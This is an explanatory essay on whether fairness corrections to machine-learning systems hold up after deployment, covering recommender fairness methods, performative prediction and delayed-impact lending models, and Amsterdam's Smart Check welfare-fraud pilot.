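A recommender typically represents each user with a profile, a list of numbers summarising their tastes. Cofair passes this profile through a layer shared by all five fairness levels and then a small extra network, called an adapter, for the chosen level. During training, a second model predicts each user's gender from the resulting profile, and Cofair adjusts the profile to make that prediction less accurate. The strength of this adjustment varies by level, and a further penalty applies whenever a user's gender is easier to predict at a stricter level than at a looser one.

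The reasoning is that if nothing in the profile reveals gender, recommendations based on it can't differ by gender. Chen, Chen and Zhao state this as an upper bound on the demographic parity gap. As printed, the bound is always at least 1. The gap can't exceed 1 anyway, so the bound rules nothing out. Their proof supports a useful bound, equal to the printed one minus 1.

In one experiment, moving from the first level to the fifth reduced the gap in top-ten recommendations by 30 per cent, from 0.271 to 0.189. NDCG, a standard score for ranking quality, fell by 5 per cent, from 0.2015 to 0.1913. Cofair gave the best trade-off between fairness and accuracy in 15 of 16 comparisons across a film dataset and a music dataset. The reported figures imply that it took about 36 seconds to train for all five levels on the film data with the simpler of two base recommenders, against 135 seconds for the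 fastest alternative.

All of these tests ran offline on stored data, so the fifth level's gap of 0.189 may not hold for next year's users. Cofair lets the operator quickly change the system's behaviour, but it does not measure the gap during operation. The operator still needs live measurements to know when to change the behaviour and by how much.

### FAIRGate

Jain, Ayiku and Fletcher (2026), in *FAIRGate*, start from the observation that the same repair does not suit every list. One user's candidates may include plenty of relevant but little-known films, while another's may include none. FAIRGate handles each list as follows:

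1. An ordinary recommender supplies 100 candidate films, and code measures the popularity and genre mix of its top ten.
2. A language model reads these measurements and chooses from five fixed policies. It can add less popular films, balance exposure between genres, limit the dominant genre, protect the user's usual mix of genres, or make no repair.
3. The language model proposes a plan for the repair, and ordinary code swaps films accordingly.
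4. The code checks that the new list meets the chosen policy without losing too much relevance. If it doesn't, the system relaxes a lower-priority policy or abandons the repair.

Jain and colleagues tested this offline on 1,000 users from a public film-rating dataset. Their measure of coverage of less popular films rose from 0.106 in the unrepaired lists to 0.128 in the repaired ones, with no loss in ranking quality. The final lists met the selected policy in 61 per cent of requests, compared with 9 per cent when the system applied the policies in a fixed order.

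That comparison favours the language model, because its lists were judged by policies it had chosen. The fixed order produced slightly less inequality of exposure between genres (0.658 against 0.667). Jain and colleagues also worked out which policy gave the largest gain on validation data without losing too much relevance. The language model selected that policy 29 per cent of the time, and the fixed order selected it 45 per cent of the time. The model chose the policy for less popular films as its main policy only once in 1,000 requests, so the improvement in those films' coverage must have come mostly from other repairs.

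The evidence is therefore stronger for checking lists before delivery than for having a language model choose the repair. Even the check rejected only 1.7 per cent of repairs in this test, so it made little difference. The experiment did not test a change in the population, which Jain and colleagues leave to future work.

### What the operator has to measure

Correcting unfairness in a running system depends on measuring it well, which requires knowing the group each item or person belongs to. This is often easy for items, since a film's studio is on record, but harder for people. Shields, like group-specific cut-offs, require each applicant's group at the moment of decision, information the operator may not have or may not be allowed to use. Cofair requires users' gender only for training, but anyone measuring the gap between genders in the deployed system would need it again.

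Some fairness measures also depend on outcomes. Cano and colleagues note that a shield for equal opportunity needs data afterwards on who deserved a favourable decision. A lender can't calculate the equal opportunity gap directly from its own records, because they lack outcomes for the people it refused.

Small groups take longer to measure. The energy shield's guarantee for two groups begins only after $(8/r)\ln(4/\eta)$ decisions, where $r$ is the smaller group's share of applicants and $\eta$ is the accepted risk of having seen too few people from either group. With $\eta$ at 5 per cent, that is about 350 decisions if the smaller group makes up a tenth of applicants, and about 3,500 if it makes up a hundredth. A lender with a few dozen applicants a week would take more than a year to reach 3,500 decisions, and anyone it treated unfairly in the meantime would already have received a decision.

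### Overshoot and lost relevance

Morik and colleagues warn that a high $\lambda$ can make rankings swing back and forth, while a low one corrects the gap slowly. Delayed updates make the swings worse. In the two-article example, the shortfall stays below 1 when the controller updates it after every ranking. If the controller updated it only after every 100 rankings, B would be 40 units behind after the first batch, then rank first throughout the second and finish 54 units ahead.

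Even a correction that works as intended can treat people differently depending on when they apply. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on fairness shields, gives an example in which a system accepts 50 per cent of group A and 35 per cent of group B in its first 1,000 decisions. With a dynamic shield, it may then accept 50 per cent of A and 72 per cent of B in the next 1,000, because the rates over all 2,000 decisions are close. The higher rate does not help the people from group B whom the system refused in the first period.

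The other drawback is a loss of relevance, since a ranking that promotes a group's items has to demote more relevant ones. Brantley, Fang and colleagues (2023) show in *Ranking with Long-Term Constraints* that much of this loss depends on when the items are promoted. They compared three controllers that each had to reach an exposure target by the end of a period. The first was designed to stay on schedule at every step. The second generalized the proportional controller, which Morik and colleagues had proposed without deriving it from an overall objective. The third timed the promotions using forecasts of demand.

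One test used viewing records from 13,000 television users and required a late-night channel to get twice its usual exposure. The forecasting controller did best because it could save most of the promotion for the hours when people wanted the channel. On data from a video app, where demand followed no such pattern, the forecasting controller did about as well as the proportional controller. The controller designed to stay on schedule lost much more relevance in both tests once meeting the target became important. These tests also used recorded data.

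Brantley and colleagues also let the operator set a penalty for missing the target. The controller stops pursuing the target when the loss of relevance would exceed that penalty. This limits the damage from an unrealistic target, but the gap may remain.

### Choosing the measure

A controller can reduce the gap it measures while another gap grows. Morik and colleagues ran FairCo on the film data with two goals, making exposure proportional to merit and making clicks proportional to merit. Pursuing the click goal could make exposure less fair than it was without any correction.

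De Pasquale and colleagues give an invented example in which showing all users their favourite creator can leave a small group worse off. A platform has two groups of 100 users each who like creator 1 and a group of 10 who like creator 2. Nobody much likes creator 3. If the platform shows everyone their favourite, creator 2 gets less than 5 per cent of all exposure. Creators in this model tend to leave when their share is below 10 per cent. If creator 2 leaves, the small group's best option has a relevance of 0.2 instead of 0.9.

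Guaranteeing every creator the same minimum share of exposure keeps creator 2 on the platform, but it also forces the platform to recommend creator 3. A minimum based on how relevant each creator's work is to users can keep creator 2 without forcing the platform to recommend creator 3. But if creator 3 were the only source of a particular political viewpoint, the equal minimum might be better. An operator can close a measured gap without predicting how users and creators will respond, but needs that prediction to decide which gap to close. De Pasquale and colleagues report that validated models of these responses are scarce.

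## The view that the trained constraint may be the wrong thing to preserve

When a system is meant to change outcomes, a gap in error rates may no longer show how the system treats people, so an operator who keeps closing that gap may be preserving the wrong thing. For example, a hospital predicts which patients will deteriorate so that its nurses can intervene. When the nurses succeed, the patient does not deteriorate, and the prediction looks wrong in the records. Some critics therefore argue that a trained constraint can lose its meaning in use. Others argue that even a constraint that keeps its meaning may leave the group it is meant to protect worse off.

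### How a successful model can come to look unfair

Mishler and Dalmasso (2022), in *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed*, make the first argument. They worked at the bank J.P. Morgan, and their reasoning runs as follows:

1. Many common fairness measures, including equal opportunity and equalized odds, compare a model's predictions with the outcomes that people later experience.
2. Organisations often deploy a model in order to change those outcomes. A doctor treats a patient whom the model flags so that the complication never happens. Researchers call such predictions performative.
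3. Deployment therefore changes how often people with given characteristics suffer the outcome, which is a concept shift.
4. If the change affects the two groups differently, a model that met the fairness measure in training can violate it in use, although neither the model nor the population has changed.

The third step follows from a short formula. Let $\pi_t$ be a person's chance of receiving help at time $t$, and let $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ be their risk of the bad outcome without and with help. The risk that appears in the records is

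$$(1-\pi_t)\,\mu_0+\pi_t\,\mu_1$$

If a person's risk is 60 per cent without help and 20 per cent with it, raising their chance of getting help from 10 to 90 per cent lowers their recorded risk from 56 to 24 per cent.

Suppose groups A and B each have 100 people. In each group, 40 people would suffer a bad outcome without help, and the model flags 30 of them and 12 of the other 60. After deployment, everyone flagged receives help, which prevents 20 bad outcomes in group A and 10 in group B.

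| Measure | Without help, both groups | In use, group A | In use, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 42% | 42% | 42% |
| Bad outcomes | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| False positive rate | 12/60 = 20% | 32/80 = 40% | 22/70 = 31% |
| Share of bad outcomes that the model missed | 10/40 = 25% | 10/20 = 50% | 10/30 = 33% |

The 20 people in group A whom the help saved now count as false positives. Group A looks worse treated on both error rates, even though it received more effective help. An operator who enforced equal false positive rates might respond by flagging fewer people in group A, which would withdraw help from the group that benefits most.

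Demographic parity still holds, because the model flags the same people as before. This complicates the case for preferring error-rate measures when outcome rates are likely to change. That case depends on label shift, but here the makeup of the group that avoids the bad outcome has changed, because it now includes many people the model flagged.

Mishler and Dalmasso also simulated a lender. A loan multiplies an applicant's odds of becoming a homeowner by ten, and a model predicts homeownership from income alone. At first, loan officers approve 30 per cent of low-income applicants in each group. Given the stated parameters, a prediction that a low-income applicant will not own a home is right about 55 per cent of the time in either group. If officers start approving 90 per cent of low-income applicants in one group only, that prediction is right 24 per cent of the time in that group. The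 extra loans account for the whole 31-point gap, because they helped more people in that group buy homes.

The argument does not apply where a decision only reveals an outcome that is already fixed. For example, an investigator who checks a welfare application does not change whether it was correct.

When decisions change outcomes, Mishler and Dalmasso recommend counterfactual measures, which use the outcome each person would have had under a baseline such as no help. The counterfactual false positive rate is the share flagged among people who would have avoided the bad outcome under that baseline. In the example, it is 12/60 in both groups, before and after deployment. A model that meets a limit on a counterfactual measure in training will continue to meet it however the organisation uses its predictions, provided the people and their responses to help stay the same.

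### Delayed impact

A stable measure may still be a poor guide to how people fare. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) asked whether a fairness constraint leaves the protected group better off after one round of lending.

In their model, a bank sees each applicant's credit score and lends to those above a cut-off, which may differ by group. The applicant's score determines $\rho$, the chance of repayment. Borrowers who repay gain 75 points in the main simulation, those who default lose 150, and applicants whom the bank refuses stay where they were. The expected change from a loan is therefore

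$$75\rho-150(1-\rho)=225\rho-150$$

which is positive when $\rho$ is above two-thirds. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repayment breaks even only when $\rho$ is 0.8. Applicants with a chance of repayment between 67 and 80 per cent would gain on average from loans that the bank does not want to make.

Liu and colleagues plot a group's average change in score against the share of the group that receives loans. They call this the outcome curve. Suppose a group consists of five equal bands, and the bank lends to the safest band first.

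| Share of the group with loans | Chance of repayment in the last band added | Average score change across the group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | +10.5 |
| 40% | 70% | +12.0 |
| 60% | 60% | +9.0 |
| 80% | 50% | +1.5 |
| 100% | 40% | −10.5 |

With no constraint, the bank lends to 20 per cent of the protected group. Under demographic parity, if that group is small enough, the bank lends to both groups at close to the rate it would have chosen for the majority alone. If that rate is 40 per cent, the protected group's average score rises more than it would have without the constraint. At 60 per cent the score still rises, but by less than with no constraint. At about 82 per cent it does not change, and at 100 per cent it falls.

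Liu and colleagues prove that demographic parity and equal opportunity can each make a protected group's average score rise, stay the same or fall. In their lending model, an unconstrained bank never lowers that average if it avoids every loan that would hurt the borrower on average. Equal opportunity is more cautious than parity when the two groups' scores have the same spread around different averages. But it can also make the bank lend less to the protected group than it would with no constraint. This happens when the bank already approves a larger share of the people who would repay in that group than in the other, which high inequality within the protected group can cause.

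Liu and colleagues then ran the model on 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, divided into black and white borrowers. When a default cost the bank four times the profit on a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered the black group's average score, while equal opportunity and unconstrained lending did not. When a default cost ten times the profit, none of the three policies lowered it, because a stricter bank lends less to everyone. The scores and default rates are real, but they assumed the score changes of 75 and 150 points, and nobody in the data received a loan under a fairness constraint.

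The case for a constraint is stronger if the bank underestimates the protected group's creditworthiness, because without a constraint the bank then lends too little to that group.

Liu and colleagues instead propose maximising the protected group's average score directly, subject to a cap on lost profit. In the five-band example, a rate of 40 per cent maximises that score. However, lending to the second band would lose the bank as much as it earns on the first, so a tight cap would keep the rate below 40 per cent. Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, turned the idea into a training algorithm called ELF. Like Shifty, ELF comes with a statistical guarantee. It keeps the chance of returning a model with an unfair long-term impact below a limit the developer sets.

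### Repeated decisions

D'Amour and colleagues at Google extended the lending model from one round to many. In *ML-fairness-gym*, Srinivasan (2020) recounts that a lender bound by equal opportunity gave the disadvantaged group significantly more loans than a profit-maximising lender did. The constrained lender also widened the gap in credit scores, because more of that group's borrowers defaulted. Whether the constraint helped therefore depends on whether access to loans or creditworthiness matters more.

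The simulations also showed that equal opportunity in every period does not guarantee equal opportunity overall. Suppose a lender approves 50 per cent of each group's repayers in one year and 80 per cent in the next. Group A has 100 repayers in the first year and 300 in the second, while group B has 300 and then 100. Over both years, the lender approves 72.5 per cent of A's repayers and 57.5 per cent of B's. An auditor who pooled the two years would find a gap of 15 percentage points, even though the lender met its constraint exactly in each year.

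In *Simulating Eutopia*, Palit, Das and colleagues (2026) let the population respond to the lender as well. The 12,000 simulated men and 12,000 simulated women, modelled on a census dataset, apply for loans more often when their group receives more approvals or grows wealthier. The table gives averages over ten runs for lenders trained to anticipate that response.

| What the lender maximises | Final wealth gap | Profit (millions) |
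|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 1,181 | 7.50 |
| Profit, with a penalty on the equal opportunity gap | 1,087 | 7.44 |
| Profit, with a penalty on the wealth gap | 47 | 4.91 |

The equal opportunity lender met its criterion early, after which the penalty faded and the lender behaved much like one optimized only for profit. Men started wealthier and eventually filed four times as many applications as women. The share of women who received a loan in a given period peaked at 5 to 7 per cent, then fell to 1.8 per cent. The true positive rates for men and women stayed equal throughout because they covered only the people who still applied.

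Palit and colleagues conclude that long-run equity requires a constraint on outcomes. Their model makes that conclusion easier to reach than Liu and colleagues' does, because borrowers lose nothing when they default. Generous lending therefore cannot make anyone poorer, which removes the main danger in the earlier model. The result also depends on the learning method. A standard learner that had the same wealth penalty but could not anticipate the population's response ended with a gap of 745 and a profit of only 0.37 million.

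### Keeping people in the system

If a group can leave, a platform might make continued participation its fairness goal. *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, by Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues, simulates loan applicants who opt out after repeated unjust denials or after seeing how their peers fare.

Raab, Boczar and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Participation via Sequential Policies*, designed a method for reaching such a goal. They imagine a video platform whose users stay only if enough of the recommendations interest them. Each group's participation rate rises with the quality of the service it receives. The platform maximises total engagement while keeping the variance of participation rates across groups below a limit. Two groups that participate at 60 and 40 per cent, for example, have a variance of 0.01.

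An ordinary constrained learner cannot pursue this goal because it treats the current users as fixed, so the constraint doesn't indicate how to change the policy to affect who participates. In Raab and colleagues' method, the platform makes small random changes to its policy and measures how participation responds. While the variance is above the limit, each update must reduce it by an estimated amount proportional to the excess. Once the variance is within the limit, the platform can concentrate on engagement.

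Raab and colleagues prove that with small enough steps this process converges to a policy that meets the limit and can't be improved by any small permitted change. The proof assumes that the platform knows how participation responds to each small change. If users take months to leave, a short experiment will miss most of the response. Raab and colleagues tested the method on partly synthetic populations built from census records and film ratings. In these tests, methods that ignored how policy affects participation often broke the limit.

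### COPF

Li and Zou (2026), in *COPF*, apply counterfactual measurement to platforms that suggest links, such as accounts to follow. Their measure compares how much being shown helps each group. For group $s$, the effect of exposure is

$$\tau_s=P(\text{link forms if shown})-P(\text{link forms if not shown})$$

Suppose 8 per cent of one group's possible links would form if the platform suggested them and 3 per cent would form without a suggestion, while the figures for another group are 6 and 1 per cent. Suggesting links adds five percentage points in both groups, so they benefit equally even though the first group ends up with more links.

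A platform could also equalise the effects by making its suggestions useless to everyone. COPF guards against this levelling down, which is also a danger in advertising, by setting a minimum effect for every group.

COPF works alongside an existing recommender:

1. The platform fills some lists at random and records the probability with which it showed each candidate.
2. It uses these probabilities to estimate what would have happened to each candidate if shown and if not shown.
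3. It compares the estimated effects across groups over a recent window.
4. If the effects differ by more than a set tolerance, it raises the scores of candidates from the group with the smaller effect.

The second step starts from a predicted link rate $\hat\mu$ and corrects it with the cases the platform actually showed. If the platform showed a candidate with probability $e$ and $Y$ is 1 when the link formed, the estimate for that candidate is

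$$\hat\mu+\frac{Y-\hat\mu}{e}$$

and for a candidate it did not show, the estimate is just $\hat\mu$. Say the prediction is 0.1, the true rate is 0.2 and $e$ is 0.25. The estimate is then 3.7 when a shown link forms, −0.3 when it does not, and 0.1 when the platform shows something else. These average 0.2, so the correction recovers the true rate from a wrong prediction.

The correction becomes noisy when $e$ is small. After deployment, Li and Zou filled 2 per cent of lists at random, with ten places for about 200 candidates. This guarantees each candidate only about a one in a thousand chance of appearing, and the formula weights such rare cases heavily. The fourth step also raises a question, because showing a group more often can make each showing more useful only through the later links and training data that the extra exposure produces.

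COPF helped most in experiments on a synthetic stream of 200,000 events with a built-in bias. With one recommender, the largest gap in effects after deployment fell from 0.048 to 0.027, and ranking quality rose. On records of Wikipedia edits and product reviews, the changes were small or mixed. Those records contain no protected attributes, so Li and Zou mainly grouped the pages and products by whether their ID numbers were odd or even. They also assumed that a link forms only if the platform shows it. This sets the second term of $\tau_s$ to zero, so the experiments did not test the comparison between suggested links and links that would have formed anyway.

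### What the records cannot settle

Counterfactual measures depend on outcomes that nobody observes, since each person either receives help or does not. In the two-group example, the records show that 80 people in group A had no bad outcome, and that the model had flagged 32 of them. The model may have raised 12 false alarms, with the help saving the other 20 people. Or the help may have done nothing, in which case only 20 people were ever at risk and the model wrongly flagged 32 of the other 80, an actual false positive rate of 40 per cent. The records after deployment would be the same in either case, so an operator with an unfair model could present its false alarms as successes.

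Data from before deployment can separate the two explanations if few people received help then and the population has not changed since, but such data soon go out of date. Random selection also works. A platform that suggests accounts to follow can do this easily, but a hospital would have to withhold treatment from patients it believes to be at risk.

The usual alternative is to assume that the records include everything that influenced both who received help and what happened to them. That assumption fails if a nurse spends more time with patients who look unwell and never writes it down, and the failure can't be detected from the data. The standard analysis also assumes that helping one person does not affect another, which is doubtful when the system allocates something scarce. For example, a job-training place may help one applicant get a job that would otherwise have gone to someone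 else. Li and Zou allow for some effects between users, but only within a limited neighbourhood of the network.

### Present inequality and future benefit

A long-run objective can also justify unequal treatment now. In the five-band example, a bank could lend to 40 per cent of the protected group and 80 per cent of the majority, and say that any more loans would damage the protected group's credit. Because of that forecast, the bank would turn away applicants, including some who would have repaid.

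The forecast may be based on little evidence. If a default lowered a borrower's score by 75 points instead of 150, lending to everyone in the example would raise the group's average score by 18 points, and the best lending rate would be anywhere from 60 to 80 per cent. The same parity constraint would then help the group at every rate above the bank's own 20 per cent. Liu and colleagues accept that their alternative is only as good as its model of outcomes. *FairSense* (2025) describes a tool for simulating long-term fairness and notes that the results depend on how accurately the simulation represents the environment.

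Developers could avoid relying wholly on a forecast by constraining both fairness in current decisions and fairness in the population's later condition. *Striking a Balance in Fairness for Dynamic Systems Through Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats these as separate requirements, so a distant benefit cannot justify unlimited present inequality. The two requirements may conflict, however.

### What a regulator can check

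Regulators need a measure they can calculate without trusting the operator's theory of what would otherwise have happened. Upturn's *The Fair Lending Model* (2026) identifies four laws as the foundation of US fair-lending regulation. One of them, the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, requires lenders to report their decisions on mortgage applications along with applicants' race and sex. Anyone can calculate approval rates from those reports, but the reports do not show how refused applicants would have fared with a loan. Upturn also describes the current US administration's efforts to dismantle this system, which could leave outsiders with less to check.

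The law may also restrict the remedies. Liu and colleagues' outcome-based policy sets a cut-off for the protected group alone, and they acknowledge that separate cut-offs may face legal challenges. A lender facing such a challenge would need to defend both its forecast and its use of race or sex in its decisions.

Mishler and Dalmasso's objection applies less to approval rates than to error rates, because successful help does not change whom the model selects. To compare error rates, an auditor needs a record of who received help as well as predictions and outcomes. Even with that record, the auditor cannot tell which false alarms were cases where the help worked unless the operator also chose some people at random to go without help.

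## Whether a model corrected for bias stays fair on live cases

Mishler and Dalmasso's objection doesn't apply to welfare checks, so a model that picks applications to investigate is a fairly clean test of whether a correction made in training lasts. Amsterdam built such a model, Smart Check, corrected it for bias and ran it on real applicants in 2023. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports analysed the model with the city's help and published the fullest technical account, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) adds interviews with the officials and their critics.

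### Smart Check

Caseworkers in Amsterdam read each new application for benefits and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworkers' screening, flag fewer people and be right more often.

The model was an explainable boosting machine, which lets staff see how much each input added to a score. It used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, the number of addresses on file and any earlier benefits. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. Smart Check recommended an investigation when the score was above 0.56. An enforcement officer then checked whether the application warranted one, according to *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's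 public Algorithm Register.

The model was trained on 3,400 past investigations of applications that caseworkers had already found suspicious, so the data did not represent typical applications. More than half were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people in practice. The city also admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

The city chose the false positive share as its fairness measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. Lighthouse Reports' figures for the original model show that this choice mattered.

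| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share (wrongly flagged, out of everyone) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate (wrongly flagged, out of those who did nothing wrong) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate (wrongly flagged, out of those flagged) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fare worse on every measure except the false discovery rate, which the city rejected as too focused on the model's efficiency. The false positive share is also easier to calculate in practice, because an operator needs only the size of each group and the results of investigating the people flagged, whereas the false positive rate requires knowing how many of the people not flagged had done nothing wrong.

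### The correction

The city first ran the model on applications made between 26 April 2021 and 28 March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged than women. The caseworkers' own mistakes more often affected women and Dutch nationals.

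The city responded by reweighting the training data by Western and non-Western nationality. It made no attempt to correct other gaps. Reweighting usually works as follows:

1. Sort the past cases into four sets, by nationality group and by outcome.
2. Work out how large each set would be if both groups had the same share of investigation-worthy cases.
3. Give every case in a set a weight equal to that size divided by the actual size.
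4. Train the model again, counting each case according to its weight.

Suppose that 600 of 1,000 past investigations were into people with a Western nationality, and that 56 per cent of the 1,000 were investigation-worthy.

| Set | Actual cases | Cases if outcome and nationality were unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, investigation-worthy | 300 | 336 | 1.12 |
| Western, not worthy | 300 | 264 | 0.88 |
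| Non-Western, investigation-worthy | 260 | 224 | 0.86 |
| Non-Western, not worthy | 140 | 176 | 1.26 |

The counts are invented, but the city's weights moved in these directions. After weighting, 56 per cent of each group is investigation-worthy, so penalising features that happen to be common among non-Western applicants improves the model's fit less than before.

This procedure doesn't take false positives into account, so the developer then has to check whether it has equalized the false positive shares. In Amsterdam, the shares were nearly identical on the test data, a better result than Agarwal and colleagues often got from reweighting.

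The correction also widened the gap in false discovery rates and worsened results for full-time parents, whom the model already wrongly flagged more often than other people. The city had not checked how the model treated parents. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that equality between nationalities overall could also hide unequal treatment of groups such as migrant women.

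### The pilot

According to Lighthouse Reports, Smart Check screened all incoming applications, nearly 1,600 in total, during a pilot from June to August 2023. Women were now 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants.

Only the nationality result tests the correction, because the city had never corrected for sex. Even so, the gap between men and women went from 14 per cent against men in the original model to 22 per cent against women in the pilot, so gaps in this system could change a lot without anyone trying to change them.

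Accounts of the model's accuracy conflict. Internal tests had shown a 20 per cent improvement over caseworkers. Lighthouse Reports found that the pilot mostly produced more investigations, which were hardly more likely to find a problem. Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, reports that the final evaluation found fewer false positives and that the model seemed to outperform the old method. The comparison is weak either way because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model had fully replaced caseworkers' screening, leaving nothing to compare it with. Pulitzer Center, however, describes people reviewing the same applications alongside the model at launch. Both accounts of the screening may be right about different months, since the pilot started in April according to the city's own pages.

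The sources also give different dates for the end of the project. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the decision to the autumn of 2024, and the newsroom's technical account to late November 2023. The November 2023 date is right, as Pulitzer Center reports that Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the council that month that he had decided to stop the pilot, and openresearch.amsterdam gives the same month. Council members endorsed his decision on 17 April 2024, after seeing the final evaluation.

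### Why the gap may have reversed

One possible cause is a change in the proportion of innocent people in each group, because the false positive share depends on that proportion. The original model's figures imply that 53 per cent of Dutch and 40 per cent of non-Dutch applicants had done nothing wrong. Those proportions are much closer to those in the past investigations than to those among ordinary applications.

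Suppose the corrected model had equal false positive shares of 15 per cent on people like these. Its false positive rates would then be 0.15/0.53 = 28 per cent for Dutch applicants and 0.15/0.40 = 37 per cent for non-Dutch applicants. If 93 per cent of live applicants in both groups had done nothing wrong, the false positive shares would become 26 and 35 per cent. The old bias against non-Dutch applicants would return, which is the opposite of what the pilot found. If 93 per cent of Dutch applicants were innocent, changed base rates could produce the reversal only if fewer than about 71 per cent of non-Dutch applicants were innocent. And if the city had already equalised the shares on realistic applications, there was a smaller difference in base rates left to cause the reversal. Changed base rates alone are therefore an unlikely cause of the nationality reversal.

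They do explain why the threshold was too low. In a sample where half the cases are investigation-worthy, a well-calibrated score of 0.56 means a 56 per cent chance. Where only 7 per cent are, the same evidence gives odds of

$$\frac{0.56}{0.44}\times\frac{0.07}{0.93}\approx0.096$$

or a chance of about 9 per cent. To be 56 per cent sure of a live case, the city would have needed a cut-off of about 0.94. (The 7 per cent is the share caseworkers flagged, so the real figure may differ.) Lighthouse Reports also concluded that the threshold was too low, and considered that easy to fix. A higher cut-off would shrink every group's false positive share and so probably the gap in percentage points. It would not necessarily make the shares equal, and if the city used 0.56 in both the test and the pilot, the cut-off cannot by itself explain why the gap changed direction.

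The features may also have become associated with different groups of people. Smart Check never saw nationality, so its gap depended on which groups had, for example, several addresses on file. Motta, Li and colleagues simulated this kind of change with a lender in *Analysing the Impact of Data Distribution Shifts on Model Fairness*. They trained a model on 2,000 synthetic records in which age and income were unrelated, and it learned to rely on income and give age almost no weight. They then changed the data so that older people were poorer on average. Under their settings, the same model would approve roughly a third of applicants aged 40 or over and two-thirds of younger ones. Something similar could have happened between the test applications and those of summer 2023, but nobody has published a comparison of the features in the two periods.

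The labels could also distort the measured bias. In the pilot, a flag counted as a false positive if an enforcement officer later judged it unwarranted. Suppose the model wrongly flags 10 in every 100 applicants from each group. If officers mistakenly judge three of the ten non-Dutch cases worth investigating, the recorded rates are 10 per cent for Dutch applicants and 7 per cent for non-Dutch applicants, and the model seems biased against the Dutch group. The pilot's gaps ran against women and Dutch nationals, as the caseworkers' earlier gaps had. This suggests that officers' judgments may have contributed, but the model could have produced the same pattern.

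### Whether chance could explain it

The articles give the pilot's total but not the number of women and men in it. Lighthouse Reports released the group counts as data files, which would allow an exact test. The total is enough for a rough one. If the pilot had 800 women and 800 men, and the model wrongly flagged a share $p_w$ of the women and $p_m$ of the men, the standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_w(1-p_w)}{800}+\frac{p_m(1-p_m)}{800}}$$

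A gap usually has to be about twice its standard error before statisticians stop attributing it to chance.

| Men wrongly flagged | Women wrongly flagged (22% more) | Gap in points | Standard error in points | Gap divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.1% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 12.2% | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 20% | 24.4% | 4.4 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

The gap between women and men therefore exceeds sampling error only if the model wrongly flagged at least about 18 per cent of all the men who applied. That rate would be high for a city whose caseworkers flagged 7 per cent in total, but it is possible given the low threshold and the 14 to 18 per cent in the original model's figures. Unequal numbers of women and men would make the minimum rate higher still.

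The audit also compared eight pairs of groups. If there were no real differences and the comparisons were independent, at least one would still look significant about a third of the time. The true figure is lower because the comparisons overlap, with three of them using different age cut-offs. However, Lighthouse Reports found that most of the gaps reversed, and it describes the gap between Dutch and immigrant applicants as substantial, though its text gives no figure. A reversal across many groups is harder to dismiss than a single one, but it is weaker evidence when the same people appear in several of the groups.

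Groot Wassink later spoke of "enormous bias", but the city's evaluation called the bias analysis inconclusive, and Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said only that the city could not definitely rule out discrimination. The figures for women and men, at least, support these more cautious assessments.

### What the audit could check

European data protection law prevented the city from releasing individual records, so Lighthouse Reports sent its tests to officials, who ran them and returned totals. This required some trust, but the newsroom saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers, which largely matched the city's internal reports. However, no one can tell from totals for eight pairs of groups how the model treated migrant women, or whether the applicants' features had changed.

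A more serious weakness is that the city failed to reproduce its own split of the data into training and test cases. If some cases in the rerun test had also been used in training, the corrected model would look better on that test than on new people. The rerun figures for that model also differed from those in the city's bias report by more than rounding would explain, although the conclusions were the same. These problems somewhat weaken the evidence that the correction worked before the pilot, and some of the apparent reversal may come from a test that was too favourable.

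### Skin conditions and intensive care

Smart Check was applied to new applicants in the same city. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) applied two medical models to entirely different groups of patients, and had data detailed enough to examine what had changed.

The first model used photographs and basic patient data to choose among 26 common skin conditions and an "other" category. Schrouff and colleagues trained it, without a fairness constraint, on 12,024 cases from a remote dermatology service in two US states. They measured accuracy as how often the model's top three guesses included the right answer. On further cases from that service, accuracy differed by at most 1.05 percentage points between age groups, so a developer who tested only on the US cases would have had no reason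 to correct the model. On 1,843 cases from Colombia, the gap was 12.86 points.

In the second case, Schrouff and colleagues did correct the model, adjusting its outputs to equalise its error rates across age groups. The model used the first 24 hours of a patient's records to predict whether they would stay in intensive care for more than three days. They trained it on patients in one Boston hospital's general intensive care units, then tested it on patients in the cardiac units, where earlier risk scores were already known to do badly.

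| | General units | Cardiac units |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gap between age groups, no correction | about 7 points | about 7 points |
| Accuracy gap between age groups, corrected | 0.8 points | 11.4 points |
| Equalized odds gap, corrected | 0.00001 | 0.16 |

In the cardiac units, the correction tripled the equalized odds gap from its original 0.05. Enforcing demographic parity instead reduced that gap to almost zero in the general units but slightly increased it in the cardiac units.

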